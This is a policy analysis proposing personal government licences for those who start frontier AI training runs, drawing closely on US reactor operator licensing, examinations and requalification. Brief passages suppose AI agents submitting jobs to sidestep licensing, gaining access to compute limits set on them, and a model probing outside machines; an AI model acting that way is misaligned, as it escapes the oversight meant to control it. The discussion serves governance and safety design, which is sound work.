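# Reactor operator licences as a model for licensing the people who launch frontier AI training runs

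## Reactor operator licences and how large training runs are started

A reactor operator licence is a personal permit to work the controls of a nuclear reactor. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees civilian nuclear power, issues each licence to one named person for one facility. Nobody may handle the controls without one, except supervised trainees and people who move fuel under a senior operator's direction. According to the NRC's *Operator Licensing* page, there are about 3,600 active licensed operators for power reactors and 350 for research and test reactors.

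The people who start training runs for the most capable AI models hold no equivalent of a reactor operator's licence. These runs can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and several writers on AI regulation have suggested that the companies behind them should need a government licence, sometimes citing the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a model. No official body appears to have proposed a licence modelled on the reactor operator's for the employees who start the runs.

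### The plant and the person

American law requires separate licences for a reactor and its operators. The Department of Energy's contents list for the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has separate sections for the commercial licences that plants need and for operators' licences. The company that holds or has applied for a plant's licence is called the *facility licensee*.

Section 107 of the Act, which covers the licensing of operators, is only a few lines long in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. In it, Congress told the Commission to set uniform conditions for licensing individuals as operators, determine their qualifications, issue the licences, and suspend them for violations when it sees fit. The NRC set out the details in its own rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (10 CFR Part 55).

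Under Part 55, anyone who manipulates the controls, roughly the equipment that directly changes the reactor's power, needs an *operator* licence. Anyone the facility licensee makes responsible for directing an operator's licensed work needs a *senior operator* licence, which also covers manipulating the controls. A company with a valid plant licence still breaks the law if it puts an unlicensed employee at the control panel, and a licensed operator who moves to a different plant has to qualify again there.

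In June 1980, fifteen months after the accident at Three Mile Island, Congress ordered the NRC to study whether plant managers, and the senior company officers responsible for operating plants, should also hold licences under section 107. It gave the Commission six months to report. Part 55 still provides for two classes of licence, operator and senior operator, and none for managers as such. A manager who decides that the reactor will run next week, but who never directs an operator's licensed work, falls outside both definitions. The person who decides that an AI training run may go ahead can resemble such a manager more than anyone in a control room.

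### The life of a personal licence

The facility licensee that will employ a reactor operator must certify that it needs an operator and ask the NRC in writing to examine her. By then she has several years of related experience and long classroom, simulator and on-the-job training, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor Operator Licensing*. A physician examines her and the employer certifies her fitness. She then takes a written examination and an operating test, and if she passes both, the NRC issues a licence for that facility and specified controls. The licence expires after six years, or earlier if she leaves the job or her employer decides that she no longer needs it. Until then she goes through *requalification*, a repeating programme of training with a written examination and a yearly operating test, and she sees a physician every two years. The NRC can suspend or revoke the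 licence for a false statement in the application, for breaking the rules, or for conduct that it judges a hazard to safe operation.

These are the rules as they stood in July 2026, and they may soon change. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026), a set of slides for a panel discussion, lists a revision of Part 55 as part of a wider rule on reactor licensing, decommissioning and operational oversight, with a draft expected in April. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported on 11 September that the NRC had proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules for existing and new plants. This is probably the same rule, proposed some months later than planned.

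### What happens in a training run

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called *weights*, that determine a model's output for any input. Training a model means using computers to adjust its weights. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses "frontier" for highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A *frontier training run* is a computing job that trains one of the most capable models of its day.

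Initial training comes first, and engineers usually call it pre-training. The program feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Engineers count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and they can estimate the total beforehand. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, the rule of thumb is

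total FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. With 100 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens this comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 29 days.

A developer knows roughly how big a training run will be before it starts, but it is much harder to predict what the resulting model will be able to do. Anderljung and colleagues base much of their case for regulation on this difficulty. They argue that dangerous capabilities can appear without anyone predicting them and go unnoticed for a while afterwards.

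Reinforcement learning usually follows initial training. The model attempts tasks, such as programming or mathematics problems, and a grader, often another program, scores the attempts. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the tasks involve tools, the model writes and executes code on real machines while it is still being trained. A long reinforcement-learning run can itself be a major undertaking, and somebody has to start it separately, perhaps months after initial training ended.

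The training program periodically saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights and whatever else it needs to continue from that point. Checkpoints exist mainly because hardware fails. Thousands of chips work in step during a large run, and one broken machine can halt them all. The run then resumes from the last checkpoint. A checkpoint is also a usable model that someone can test, copy, steal, or use as the starting point for a new run.

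### The scheduler and the people around it

Many teams share the chips in a cluster of this size, and they get access through a *scheduler*, software that assigns chips to jobs. The *submitter* writes a job description specifying the program to run, its settings and data, the number of chips, and any checkpoint to start from. The scheduler checks the submitter's permissions and the team's quota, then places the job in a queue. When enough chips are free, it reserves them and starts the program on every machine. The submitter may only have to type one command, much like the command for a ten-minute experiment but requesting more chips.

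The *authoriser* decides that the company will use its chips for this run. In a small experiment, the submitter and the authoriser can be the same engineer. For a flagship model, the authoriser is more likely to be an executive or a committee with no reason to open the scheduler. Practice differs between companies. The developer may also rent the machines from a *compute host*, another firm that runs the data centre and can see that a job is using ten thousand chips without knowing what the job is for.

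Once the run is going, engineers take turns on call. Monitoring software alerts them when a machine fails or the model's error suddenly climbs, and they can pause the job, return to an earlier checkpoint, skip a batch of bad data or change a setting such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. Much of the restarting is automatic and may happen with nobody watching. This is much less like starting a reactor than the phrase "launching a training run" might suggest, because a single run may start and stop many times, and either a person or a script may trigger each start.

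Deployment, when people put the model to use, is the last of three stages set out in a Lawfare article. A *large deployment job* loads copies of a trained model onto many chips and keeps them answering requests, with no natural end point. The requests may come from the public, from other companies' software, or from the developer's own staff and automated agents. Engineers often release a model to a small share of users first and widen the share over days, and software may add or remove copies as demand changes, without a human decision each time. The boundary with training is also blurred. Anderljung and colleagues observe that developers often use models internally and have paid testers try them before any wide release, and that some models may never be released generally.

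### Licence, certification and authorisation

Licences, certifications and employer authorisations are easy to confuse. A *licence* is permission from the state to do work that is illegal without it. A *certification* is a statement by a public or private body that a person or organisation meets a standard. Someone without it may still do the work, though customers or employers may prefer someone who has it. An employer's *authorisation* is the company's own decision to let an employee do something. The company can give or withdraw it at any time, and the state has no part in it unless another law applies.

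Nuclear plants rely on arrangements of all three sorts. An industry body, the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, reviews and accredits the operator training programmes, while the NRC monitors the board's work. That is close to certification, though of a programme and not of a person. The NRC licenses the individual. Then the employer still has to put her on shift, and it may decline to. (Part 55 also uses "certify" for the employer's signed statements about an applicant's health and training. Those are evidence towards a licence and give no permission by themselves.)

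The people who launch training runs at an AI developer need only the company's permission. A submitter can start a large job because the company has given her account the rights and the quota, and an authoriser can approve it because of his position. Neither has to show anyone outside the company that they are competent.

Most proposals for government involvement have concerned the company or its product. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants developers to need a training licence if they plan to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring government approval at three stages: training, the release of a model's weights, and access through a programming interface. It draws on the NRC's requirement for a construction permit and an operating licence, both of which apply to the plant. Anderljung and colleagues treat licensing as a preventive measure, since a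 fine comes only after a breach, but they would reserve it for the highest-risk activities and only where other approaches look inadequate. They add in a footnote that a government could license "either the activity or the entity". They also cite a precedent that is closer to licensing individuals, the US Federal Select Agent Program, which requires most people who possess or use certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register with the government.

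*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey, describes similar borrowing from nuclear regulation in work on domestic safety. That work draws on the NRC's structure and powers, the duty of a developer to show that risks stay below a set threshold, liability rules, and incident reporting, all of which concern institutions.

Two other papers each cover part of the idea of licensing the people who launch training runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests giving several parties digital votes or vetoes over the use of large amounts of computing power. The paper compares this to the locks on nuclear weapons that open only when more than one authorised person acts, and calls the scheme speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. The scheme would control the launch, but a party could hold a vote without having passed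 an examination. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022) discusses licensing individual AI developers, as is done in some professions, but does not tie the licence to any particular act.

### The question

The proposal would require a personal licence for the person who submits a frontier training run or a large deployment job, the person who authorises it, or both. A public body would examine applicants and could suspend or revoke their licences.

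Licensing only the person who submits the run would follow the reactor operator model most closely, since she performs the act, but she may have had no say in whether the run should happen. Licensing only the person who authorises it would cover whoever makes that decision, which is the level Congress was looking at in 1980. Licensing both would resemble the pairing of operator and senior operator, except that a senior operator is qualified to work the controls herself, while an executive who approves a training run may never have submitted a job.

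If a rule binds only the company, the person who starts a training run has no personal legal stake in compliance. A licence she could lose would give her a reason to refuse to start a run that broke the rule. Harm can begin before public release, through theft of the weights or use inside the company, so a check at the start of a run would come in time for cases that a check at release would miss. The scale also looks manageable, since the NRC already oversees nearly 4,000 licensed operators and only a few developers train frontier models. The main doubt is whether anyone yet understands training runs well enough to write an examination that identifies who can launch one safely. A reactor operator, by comparison, can learn how a known plant responds to each movement of its controls.

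## Which act would need a licence

A rule that licenses people has to name the act that requires a licence. The NRC does this with one definition. Section 55.4 of its rules, in *Operators' Licenses* on the eCFR (the US government's continually updated online edition of its regulations), defines a reactor's *controls* as "apparatus and mechanisms the manipulation of which directly affects the reactivity or power level". Reactivity measures whether the chain reaction is growing, steady or dying away. When an operator withdraws a control rod, reactivity rises and the reactor's power climbs.

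The word "directly" matters because much other equipment can change a reactor's power indirectly. In most American plants, opening a steam valve on the turbine side sends cooler water back to the reactor, which raises reactivity. Section 50.54(j), in the current eCFR text, lets people without a licence operate such equipment, but only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator or senior operator at the controls.

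The rest of 50.54(i) to (m) sets conditions on the plant's own licence, so the company is responsible for meeting them. It must keep unlicensed people off the controls, designate the senior operators who direct licensed work, and have someone with a licence at the controls whenever the plant is running. Under the general rule, a senior operator may be on call during ordinary running but must be at the plant for the initial start-up and approach to power, for refuelling, and for recovery from an unplanned shutdown or a significant drop in power. The rule for power reactors is stricter. They must have a senior operator in the control room throughout operation, in addition to the person at the controls, and a minimum crew on each shift.

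Starting a reactor therefore falls under the general licence to manipulate its controls, though it calls for closer supervision than most such work. A close copy of this arrangement for AI would require a licence to change a training run's settings at any point in the run, and would have a more senior person present when the run first starts. A licence that covered only the launch would follow the reactor model less closely.

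Section 55.13 lets two kinds of learner work the controls without a licence, provided that a licence holder directs them and is present: students at a research or training reactor, and trainees in an approved company programme at a power plant. Trainees could hardly qualify for a licence without some such exemption, because an applicant must show that she has carried out at least five significant manipulations affecting reactivity or power, on the plant or on a simulator of it.

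Besides tying a licence to one facility and specified controls, the conditions in eCFR's *Licenses* forbid the holder to transfer it. A senior operator's licence also carries a power. In an emergency, 50.54(x) allows the company to depart from its licence conditions if public safety needs the action at once and no permitted action that would protect the public as well is immediately apparent. Under 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator, at the least, has to approve the departure before anyone acts. (At a plant that has closed for good, a certified fuel handler may approve it instead.)

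Public comments on the planned revision of Part 55 close on 9 November 2026, according to PRIA's *NRC Lists Safe Minor Changes to Nuclear Plant Operating Licenses*, published on a site that tracks federal rules.

### A first definition for training runs

The reactor definition of controls does not work if it is translated word for word. If the controls are whatever directly changes a model's weights, they include the training program itself, which changes the weights many thousands of times without anyone touching it. The settings file, the training code, the data and, in a reinforcement-learning run, the grader all affect each change, and at a large developer a great many people may be able to edit at least one of these.

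A reactor has few controls because they act on a single physical quantity that instruments can measure, that responds quickly, and that bears directly on the danger. Training has no comparable quantity. Next-token prediction error is easy to measure, but it falls throughout a healthy run, and an engineer can infer little from it about whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. The amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger, but a company can estimate it before the run starts, which makes it the obvious quantity to use in defining the licensed act.

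A first draft of the rule could define *launch controls* as the accounts, commands and settings whose use directly causes a covered run to start. A *covered run* would be a training run that will use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the threshold that ControlAI proposed for a company's training licence.

Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so suppose that the run achieves 40% of the peak:

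100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

At this rate the run passes 10²⁶ FLOP after about 29 days. If it continues for 100 days, it reaches about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Several acts could count as the launch of a training run. Suppose a committee of executives sets the cluster aside in March, the research lead fixes the model's size and data in May, and an engineer submits the job on 1 June. The run crosses the compute threshold around 30 June, when nobody takes any action. That date also varies with chip utilisation, coming about ten days later at 30% and about six days earlier at 50%. The definition therefore has to use the planned total compute, which follows from the number of weights and training tokens and does not depend on utilisation.

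A developer may change its plans during a run. A run planned to stop after 25 days would use about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and need no licence holder. If someone edits the settings file on day 24 to raise the number of training tokens by a fifth, the total exceeds the threshold. That edit is as much a launch as the original command, so the definition has to cover it.

Under the wording so far, the engineer launches the 100-day run when she enters the command on 1 June, although she had less say in the run than anyone else involved. Another person or an automated system will probably start it again later.

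### Restarts after faults

Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), contains one of the better public records of training interruptions. During 54 days of initial training on about 16,000 chips, the job stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Of these interruptions, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Using Meta's figures, *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training jobs running through such faults, gives an average of 2.7 hours between failures for the Llama 3 job and 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 chips.

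The cluster in the example has about six times as many chips. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a 100-day run would stop about 5,600 times. The rise may be slower. In Meta's two averages, sixteen times the chips brought only about three times the failures, and extending that pattern gives about 1,800 stops. Two data points from different jobs are weak evidence for a trend, and hardware and recovery software have changed since 2024. But even the lower figure means about 18 restarts a day. The NRC can require a senior operator at the plant for recovery from an unplanned shutdown because such shutdowns are uncommon. A developer that copied this rule would need someone on duty at all times to approve routine restarts.

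A restart also may not involve a person. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) states that somebody had to submit a new job to the queue by hand after each error, though it adds that the scheduler can chain jobs so that the next one starts automatically. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora Super Computer* (2026) describes reserving spare machines at launch. When a machine failed, software swapped in a spare and relaunched the run. A definition based on who enters the command would require a licence for Salamandra's restarts but not for Aurora's, even though they are technically the same event.

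It would be better to exempt any restart that merely continues the run. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on finding the faulty machine in a large job, describes an ordinary restart as rebuilding the job and restoring every process from the latest checkpoint known to be complete and clean. If the program, the settings and the place in the data are also unchanged, the run continues as it would have without the fault. A computer can check this automatically. The developer records a digital fingerprint of the code and settings when a licence holder approves the run, and the scheduler compares it with the current fingerprint at each restart.

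A fingerprint rule could delay restarts after routine failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a training run of several months involves continuous updates to data, algorithms and engineering. Because failures are frequent, ByteDance holds some code changes until the next one to avoid a separate stop. Its system identified 38,236 explicit failures, such as crashes, and 5,948 less visible ones in three months, apparently across many jobs. So a restart that looks in the logs like recovery from a broken machine may also bring in new code. Each restart that did so would have to wait for a licence holder, unless the developer kept the code that affects learning separate from the code that moves data between machines.

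Changing the number of chips causes the same problem. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), on running reinforcement learning at scale, describes a system that saves an extra checkpoint when online services reclaim its chips and can later resume on a cluster of a different size. The resumed run then has different settings, although the engineers intend the model to learn the same things. A strict fingerprint would flag this restart, but one loose enough to allow it could also miss changes that matter.

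### Changes in mid-run

Training runs stop because of human decisions as well as hardware. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training speed, lists human interventions among the causes, including adjusting the run's settings and moving chips to other work. *BootSeer* (2025), which studies start-up delays in production training, describes how engineers return a model to a checkpoint where its error was still falling and restart it several times to find out what went wrong. These restarts involve judgement, and engineers may try a different setting each time. They resemble a reactor operator's work at the controls far more than the command that first launches the run does.

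Calling every such adjustment a launch would be excessive. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, mostly affects how quickly and stably the model learns, but a change in the data mix can affect what it learns to do. If a developer replaces a tenth of the remaining text with virology papers, the planned FLOP total stays the same, but the finished model may be considerably more dangerous. A definition based only on computing would not capture this change, and nobody can reliably predict how much virology text would make the model too dangerous.

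The rule for reactor equipment other than controls is more useful here than the definition of controls. A developer could let any qualified engineer propose a change to the data or the grader, but require that the licence holder on duty know about the change and consent to it before it takes effect. A weaker rule would do for the learning rate and similar settings. Part 53, the NRC's newer framework for advanced reactors, drops the consent requirement. Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, workers may manipulate equipment other than controls that can affect reactivity as long as someone with the appropriate licence is monitoring plant conditions. An engineer could likewise adjust the learning rate within an approved range while a licence holder watches the run, or at least receives its alerts.

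Stopping a training run should need no licence. At a reactor, even a shutdown counts as manipulating the controls, because it changes reactivity. Pausing a training run wastes money, but the last checkpoint survives and the pause creates little danger. A rule that made a junior engineer find a licence holder before halting a model that had begun probing outside machines would be worse than no rule. The AI counterpart of 50.54(x) and (y) would therefore be narrower, covering only cases in which the safest response departs from the approved plan but the run continues. For example, staff might need to move the run quickly to machines with no outside connection, and the licence holder on duty would have to approve the move first.

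### Small runs, later training and several sites

Suppose a developer trains a model in four consecutive jobs of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each starting from the previous job's checkpoint. No job passes 10²⁶ FLOP, but training the final model has taken 3.6 × 10²⁶ in total. The remedy is to count all the compute used to train one set of weights, across all jobs.

But cumulative counting catches too much. *BootSeer* describes several teams taking the same base model, trying a change on it, and dropping the idea if it doesn't quickly show an improvement. Each trial inherits the base model's total, so if the base is the 3.5 × 10²⁶ model from the example, even a ten-minute experiment exceeds the threshold as soon as it starts. The rule therefore needs a separate threshold that counts only new compute. If this were 10²⁴ FLOP, the whole cluster would reach it in about seven hours, and a team with 1,000 of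 the same chips would reach it in about 29 days. Most experiments would fall below that.

Some dangerous training jobs would also fall below the compute threshold for a licence. A short job on a few chips can undo much of a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch that job would require nearly every researcher at the company to hold a licence. Cumulative counting also misses a smaller model that a developer trains from scratch on a large model's answers, because the small model's total starts at zero. A personal licence for large launches therefore cannot cover every dangerous job, and the developer would have to control access to the weights by other means.

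For reinforcement learning on an existing model, the definition of the licensed act should count the computing used to generate attempts as well as the computing used to adjust the weights. Generating a token takes roughly 2N operations, where N is the number of weights, while learning from one takes roughly 6N. If the model makes four attempts at each task and learns from only one, generation uses 8N operations for every 6N of learning. A definition that counted only adjustments to the weights would therefore miss more than half the computing. The attempts should also count because a model with tools executes code on real machines while making them.

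It is hard to say when a reinforcement-learning run starts, because part of it can be active while another part is stopped. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* distinguishes *learners*, the processes that adjust the weights, from *rollout workers*, which generate the attempts. They hold different information and may advance at different speeds. One system in the survey lets unaffected rollout workers keep generating while a failed learner recovers. The least bad choice is probably to treat a run as started when the learner first updates the weights from graded attempts, and the addition of new tasks or tools as a change that needs consent.

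A licence for one named facility fits awkwardly with a training run across several data centres, but the nuclear rules already partly address this. Part 55 allows one licence to cover two or more facilities if it identifies them all, and Part 53, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of operator and senior operator licenses*, refers to the "facility or facilities" for which the NRC issues the licence. Licences are limited to named facilities because an operator has learnt how one plant behaves. A training engineer has to know her employer's training code, scheduler and monitoring, which may be identical in Texas and Ohio but quite different at a rival's data centre next door. It therefore makes sense to tie her licence to the developer's training system, wherever its machines are.

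Launches that cross borders are harder to license. An engineer in Toronto can start a job in Texas, and one in Texas can start a job on chips in Norway. US reactor operator licences don't raise this problem because the operator works in the same building as the reactor. A launch licence would have to cover launches on chips in the country, launches by people in the country, or both. Enforcing it against a foreign engineer would in practice mean enforcing it against the owner of the chips.

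### Large deployment jobs

A computing threshold makes little sense for deployment. A model with a trillion weights that handles ten trillion tokens a day uses about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in five days. A harmless service would cross that threshold simply by being popular, while a dangerous model used by only a few people might never reach it. A staged release also has no single command that a rule could treat as the launch.

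The licensed act could instead be the first time a developer runs a covered model for anyone outside the team that trained and tested it, including the developer's other staff and automated agents. Giving the model an important new power, such as permission to execute code, would also be a licensed act, but adding a thousand more copies of a model already in service would not.

Part 53 contains a rule that fits this last case closely. Power plants sometimes practise *load following*, in which the reactor's output rises and falls with demand on the grid. Part 53 permits this if an automatic protection system with cautious settings, an automated control system, or a licensed person can immediately refuse a demand that could threaten safety. The requirement for a licence holder to monitor the manipulation of other equipment does not apply during load following. A deployment job could work the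 same way. The software could add copies as traffic grows, up to a limit that a licence holder had set, and would reject any request beyond it.

### Runs that AI agents submit

An AI agent that can write and execute code can also submit a training job to the scheduler. If the rule applies to the person who submits the job, a developer could avoid the licence by giving an agent an account and having it submit the job instead.

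The trainee exemption seems a poor fit for AI agents. An agent cannot hold a licence, but the exemption might let it submit jobs under the direction and in the presence of somebody who does. At a reactor, the trainee works at human speed, and the licence holder standing beside him can see which control he is reaching for and stop him. An agent may submit dozens of jobs in an hour, and a supervisor would have to inspect the code and settings in each one. Sitting at the same screen would add almost nothing, and some supervisors would simply click "approve". The exemption also exists so that trainees can become operators and stop needing it, whereas an agent would stay under it indefinitely.

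It is still worth requiring a licence holder to direct covered runs, even if she is not physically present. The agent could prepare everything, and the licence holder would read the plan and enter the approval herself, through an account the agent cannot use.

The load-following rule suits smaller jobs better. The developer lets an agent submit any job within a limit, and the scheduler rejects the rest. An agent confined to 1,000 of the chips in the example would need nearly eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A hundred agents with the same allowance could reach it in 29 days if they all worked on one set of weights, so the limit has to cover the total compute used to train each model as well as each agent's account. The agents also must not have permission to change the limit. A conservative limit on a reactor works partly because the grid, which sends the demands, can't reset it. Software agents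 run inside the developer's own systems, where they could much more easily gain access to the limits set on them.

### The developer's staff on another company's machines

The NRC can rely on the facility licensee to vouch for an operator because the licensee knows whether she is competent and can bar her from the control room.

Frontier training often splits these functions between the developer, which employs the engineer and writes the training code, and the compute host, which can cut the power. If the host acted as the facility licensee, it would have to certify that another company's employee understood software the host had never seen. It might also have to certify that employee again for each contract, and a developer that rented from three hosts would need three sets of licences for the same people doing the same work.

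If the developer took that part, the certificates would come from people who could judge them. But the developer does not control who can rent chips. Its engineer could open a new account with a different host, which would have no reason to ask for a licence.

The duties can be divided between the developer and the host. The developer would sponsor and train the licence holder, whose licence would lapse if she left, as a reactor operator's does. The host would have a reduced form of the duty in 50.54(i). It could not let a job above a certain number of chips and days proceed without a licence holder's current approval, which it could check against a public register without looking inside the job.

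The check would fail if several engineers shared an account, since the host could not tell who had given the approval. Just as an operator's licence cannot be transferred, the approving account would have to belong to one person. Splitting a run among hosts is a harder problem to solve, because each host would see only a modest job and only the developer would know the total.

### Submitter, authoriser or host

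Licensing the person who submits a training job has the advantage that the scheduler already logs the submission, with a time and an account name. But a company could easily meet the requirement without changing how it works, by having one licensed engineer submit every large job that others design. She would have little in common with a reactor operator beyond performing the physical act, because an operator watches how the plant responds and adjusts it, while she might finish her part in a minute.

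The authoriser can know the purpose of a run, its size and the results of earlier tests, and can refuse it. But the authoriser may be hard to identify, because approval can emerge from a budget, meetings and a message that nobody objected to. Companies' internal sign-off rules may name someone, but companies can change the name when it suits them. The nuclear rule requires the plant's owner to designate the people who direct licensed work, and a regulator could require a developer to do the same. It could also require a named person to enter the approval in the scheduler before a covered run can start, which would make authorising a run as definite an act as moving a reactor control.

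The licence holder would need to understand what he was approving. A senior operator's standard would rule out a chief executive who has never trained a model, and the licence would probably go to an experienced engineer or research lead. Executives could still forbid a run or refuse to pay for it, but if the licence holder refused to approve one, they would have to find another licence holder who agreed before starting it.

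If the host's staff held the licences, the licence holders would have less stake in the developer's deadlines. But these staff know the least about the run, and where a developer owns its data centre, they work for the developer too. Technicians who replace chips and relaunch jobs others have approved have little to decide. Requiring the host to check, which it can do with software, is more important than licensing its technicians.

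With these amendments, the definition might read as follows:

> A developer may not start a covered run, or continue one after a material change, until a licensed authoriser has entered an approval in the scheduler. A *covered run* is all the computing that goes into one set of weights, across every site and job, if the planned total exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP and the new work exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP. A *material change* is a change to the data, the grader, the tools open to the model or the planned total. A restart that changes none of these needs no approval, and anyone may stop a run.

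Deployment would need its own clause, triggered by first use outside the training team. The two thresholds are placeholders, and a regulator would have to revise them as chips and training methods improved. The word "material" would cause the most argument, since correcting a few thousand faulty documents and adding a library of virology both change the data. The NRC can rely on the word "directly" for a comparable judgement because engineers know how a reactor responds to its equipment. Developers would probably have to settle the boundary case by case with the regulator, and the licence holder on duty would have to apply it, even at night.

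## Examinations and requalification

An authoriser may have to decide at two in the morning whether a change to the training data is material. A public body would want evidence that authorisers can make such decisions before licensing them. For reactor operators, the NRC gets this evidence from a written examination, an operating test, and retesting for as long as the licence lasts.

### Where the questions come from

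The plant's owner lists the tasks that licensed staff perform, sets objectives for what a person must know and be able to do for each, builds its training on those objectives, and revises the training according to how trainees later perform at work. Under section 55.41 in the eCFR, the examination questions come partly from these objectives and partly from the plant's documents, such as its safety analysis, system manuals, operating procedures and reports of past incidents.

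NUREG-1021, the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, gives the details of the examination. The current edition is Revision 12, from September 2021. Examination writers use it with a catalogue of knowledge and abilities for the type of reactor. They sample from the catalogue systematically and at random, which makes it hard to tailor an examination to what that year's candidates know best.

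A candidate can apply only after the company certifies that she has finished its training. The company either describes her courses and her experience of starting up and shutting down the reactor, or states that she completed an NRC-approved programme. The NRC may waive the examination and test for someone who has had extensive experience at a comparable plant in the past two years, worked there competently, and learnt the new plant's procedures.

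### The written examination

Section 55.41 lists fourteen topics for operators, and each exam paper samples those that apply to the plant. Two cover basic science: reactor theory and the physics of heat and fluids. Four cover the plant's design and behaviour: the core, the primary system that carries heat away from it, the secondary and auxiliary systems, and the plant's response to changes in load, temperature or pressure. Four more cover control and protection: the mechanisms that change reactivity, the control and safety systems, the emergency systems, and shielding and containment. Another three are radiation monitoring, radiation safety, and the handling of radioactive materials. The remaining topic is the plant's procedures, from routine to emergency.

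A candidate for a senior licence faces questions on all of this and on seven further topics in section 55.43. She must know the conditions in the plant's licence, its operating limits and the reasons for them, and how to get authority to change its design or operation. She must also be able to assess the plant's condition and choose the right procedure. The other three topics are radiation hazards, changes to the core, and fuel handling. An authoriser's job is closest to the topics about limits and authority, which involve relatively little physics.

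Each question is worth one point, and the pass mark is 80%, with no rounding up. A candidate for a senior licence must also score at least 70% (18 correct answers) on the 25 questions that only senior candidates answer. If she sits those 25 alone, as a retake or on promotion from operator, she needs 80% (20 correct answers). Operator candidates have six hours for their paper, and candidates taking both parts have nine.

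### The operating test

The operating test covers a sample of the thirteen abilities listed in section 55.45. The candidate may have to carry out the checks before a start-up, bring the reactor from shutdown to a set power level or back, respond to alarms, read the instruments, control the plant in normal operation, and achieve the intended result in an emergency. The list also covers the heat-removal systems, the auxiliary and emergency systems, the radiation monitors, radiation hazards and the emergency plan. She must also show that she can take on the responsibilities of the post and work in a control room team without breaching the plant's procedures or licence.

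Part of the test is a walkthrough of fifteen set tasks, or ten for an operator seeking promotion. Most take place in the control room or simulator and the rest out in the plant. For each task, the examiner describes the starting conditions, says whether there is a time limit, and watches. Some tasks require the candidate to use an alternative method from the plant's procedures. She may consult the documents operators normally have to hand but must know certain emergency actions from memory. If operators at the plant normally have a colleague check each step, she can ask the examiner to play that role, and he will acknowledge whatever she proposes, whether or not it is correct.

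The candidate then joins a crew in a simulator for two or three scenarios, each lasting an hour to an hour and a half. An instructor plays everyone outside the control room, including plant management. A mistake counts against the person who made it even if a crewmate corrects it, and the examiner may treat silence about a colleague's mistake as agreement.

Some actions in a scenario are critical tasks, and NUREG-1021 requires an objective limit for each. It gives the example of an instruction to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. That instruction fails as a test standard because a candidate who waited until the pressure reached zero would still have met it.

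Most of the examination and requalification process depends on a *plant-referenced simulator*, which models a specific plant's control room and uses its procedures. Under section 55.46, the simulator must respond to the operator as the real plant would, both in normal operation and in the accidents it was designed to simulate. If trainees use it for their required control manipulations, its physics must match the plant's most recent fuel load. The company must test the simulator throughout its life, correct any discrepancies, and disclose any failures still uncorrected at the time of an operating test. With the NRC's approval, it may use a more limited simulator, or the plant itself, for the operating test.

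### Who writes the papers, and what follows a failure

A power company may write, supervise and grade its own candidates' written exams, and may draft their operating tests. The NRC must approve both in advance. The NRC writes the written exams itself if the company asks, if the NRC overrules the company's choice to write them, or if the candidates are for a research or test reactor.

The company knows the plant best, but it also needs staff, so it has a reason to want easy exams. NRC approval counters this only if the agency's examiners can tell an easy exam from a fair one. According to *Operator Licensing Program Office Update* (Anderson, 2026), the NRC plans to stop requiring each regional office to prepare at least one exam a year and instead have the offices prepare them when needed. Its examiners may then get less practice.

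An applicant who fails the exam can apply again two months after the denial, with a signed statement from her employer about her extra training. She must wait six months after a second denial and two years after each later one. If she passed only one of the two parts, she can ask the NRC to excuse her from repeating it.

### Requalification and active status

Section 55.59 requires requalification programmes to run back to back, each lasting at most 24 months. The NRC normally accepts the company's statement that a licence holder has passed the comprehensive written examination and the yearly operating test, but it can conduct both itself. When it does, the licence holder has three hours for the written examination, and the operating test consists of five walkthrough tasks and usually two simulator scenarios of about an hour each. The NRC may bar a licence holder who fails from licensed duties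 until she completes more training.

Companies must have their operators practise the 27 manipulations and faults listed in the rule, unless the NRC has approved a programme based on the company's own job analysis. Operators practise twelve of these every year, including start-up, shutdown, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. They practise the other fifteen, such as control rods that will not move or a failed nuclear instrument, every two years. Most operators will never face a serious loss of coolant at work, so they rehearse it on the simulator.

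To stay on duty, licence holders must pass tests and regularly work in a post that requires the licence. Each calendar quarter, they must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in such a post and be responsible for its duties. Those who fall short can return only after 40 hours on shift under the direction of another licence holder, including a complete tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts. At research reactors, the minimum is four hours a quarter, and six supervised hours restore active status.

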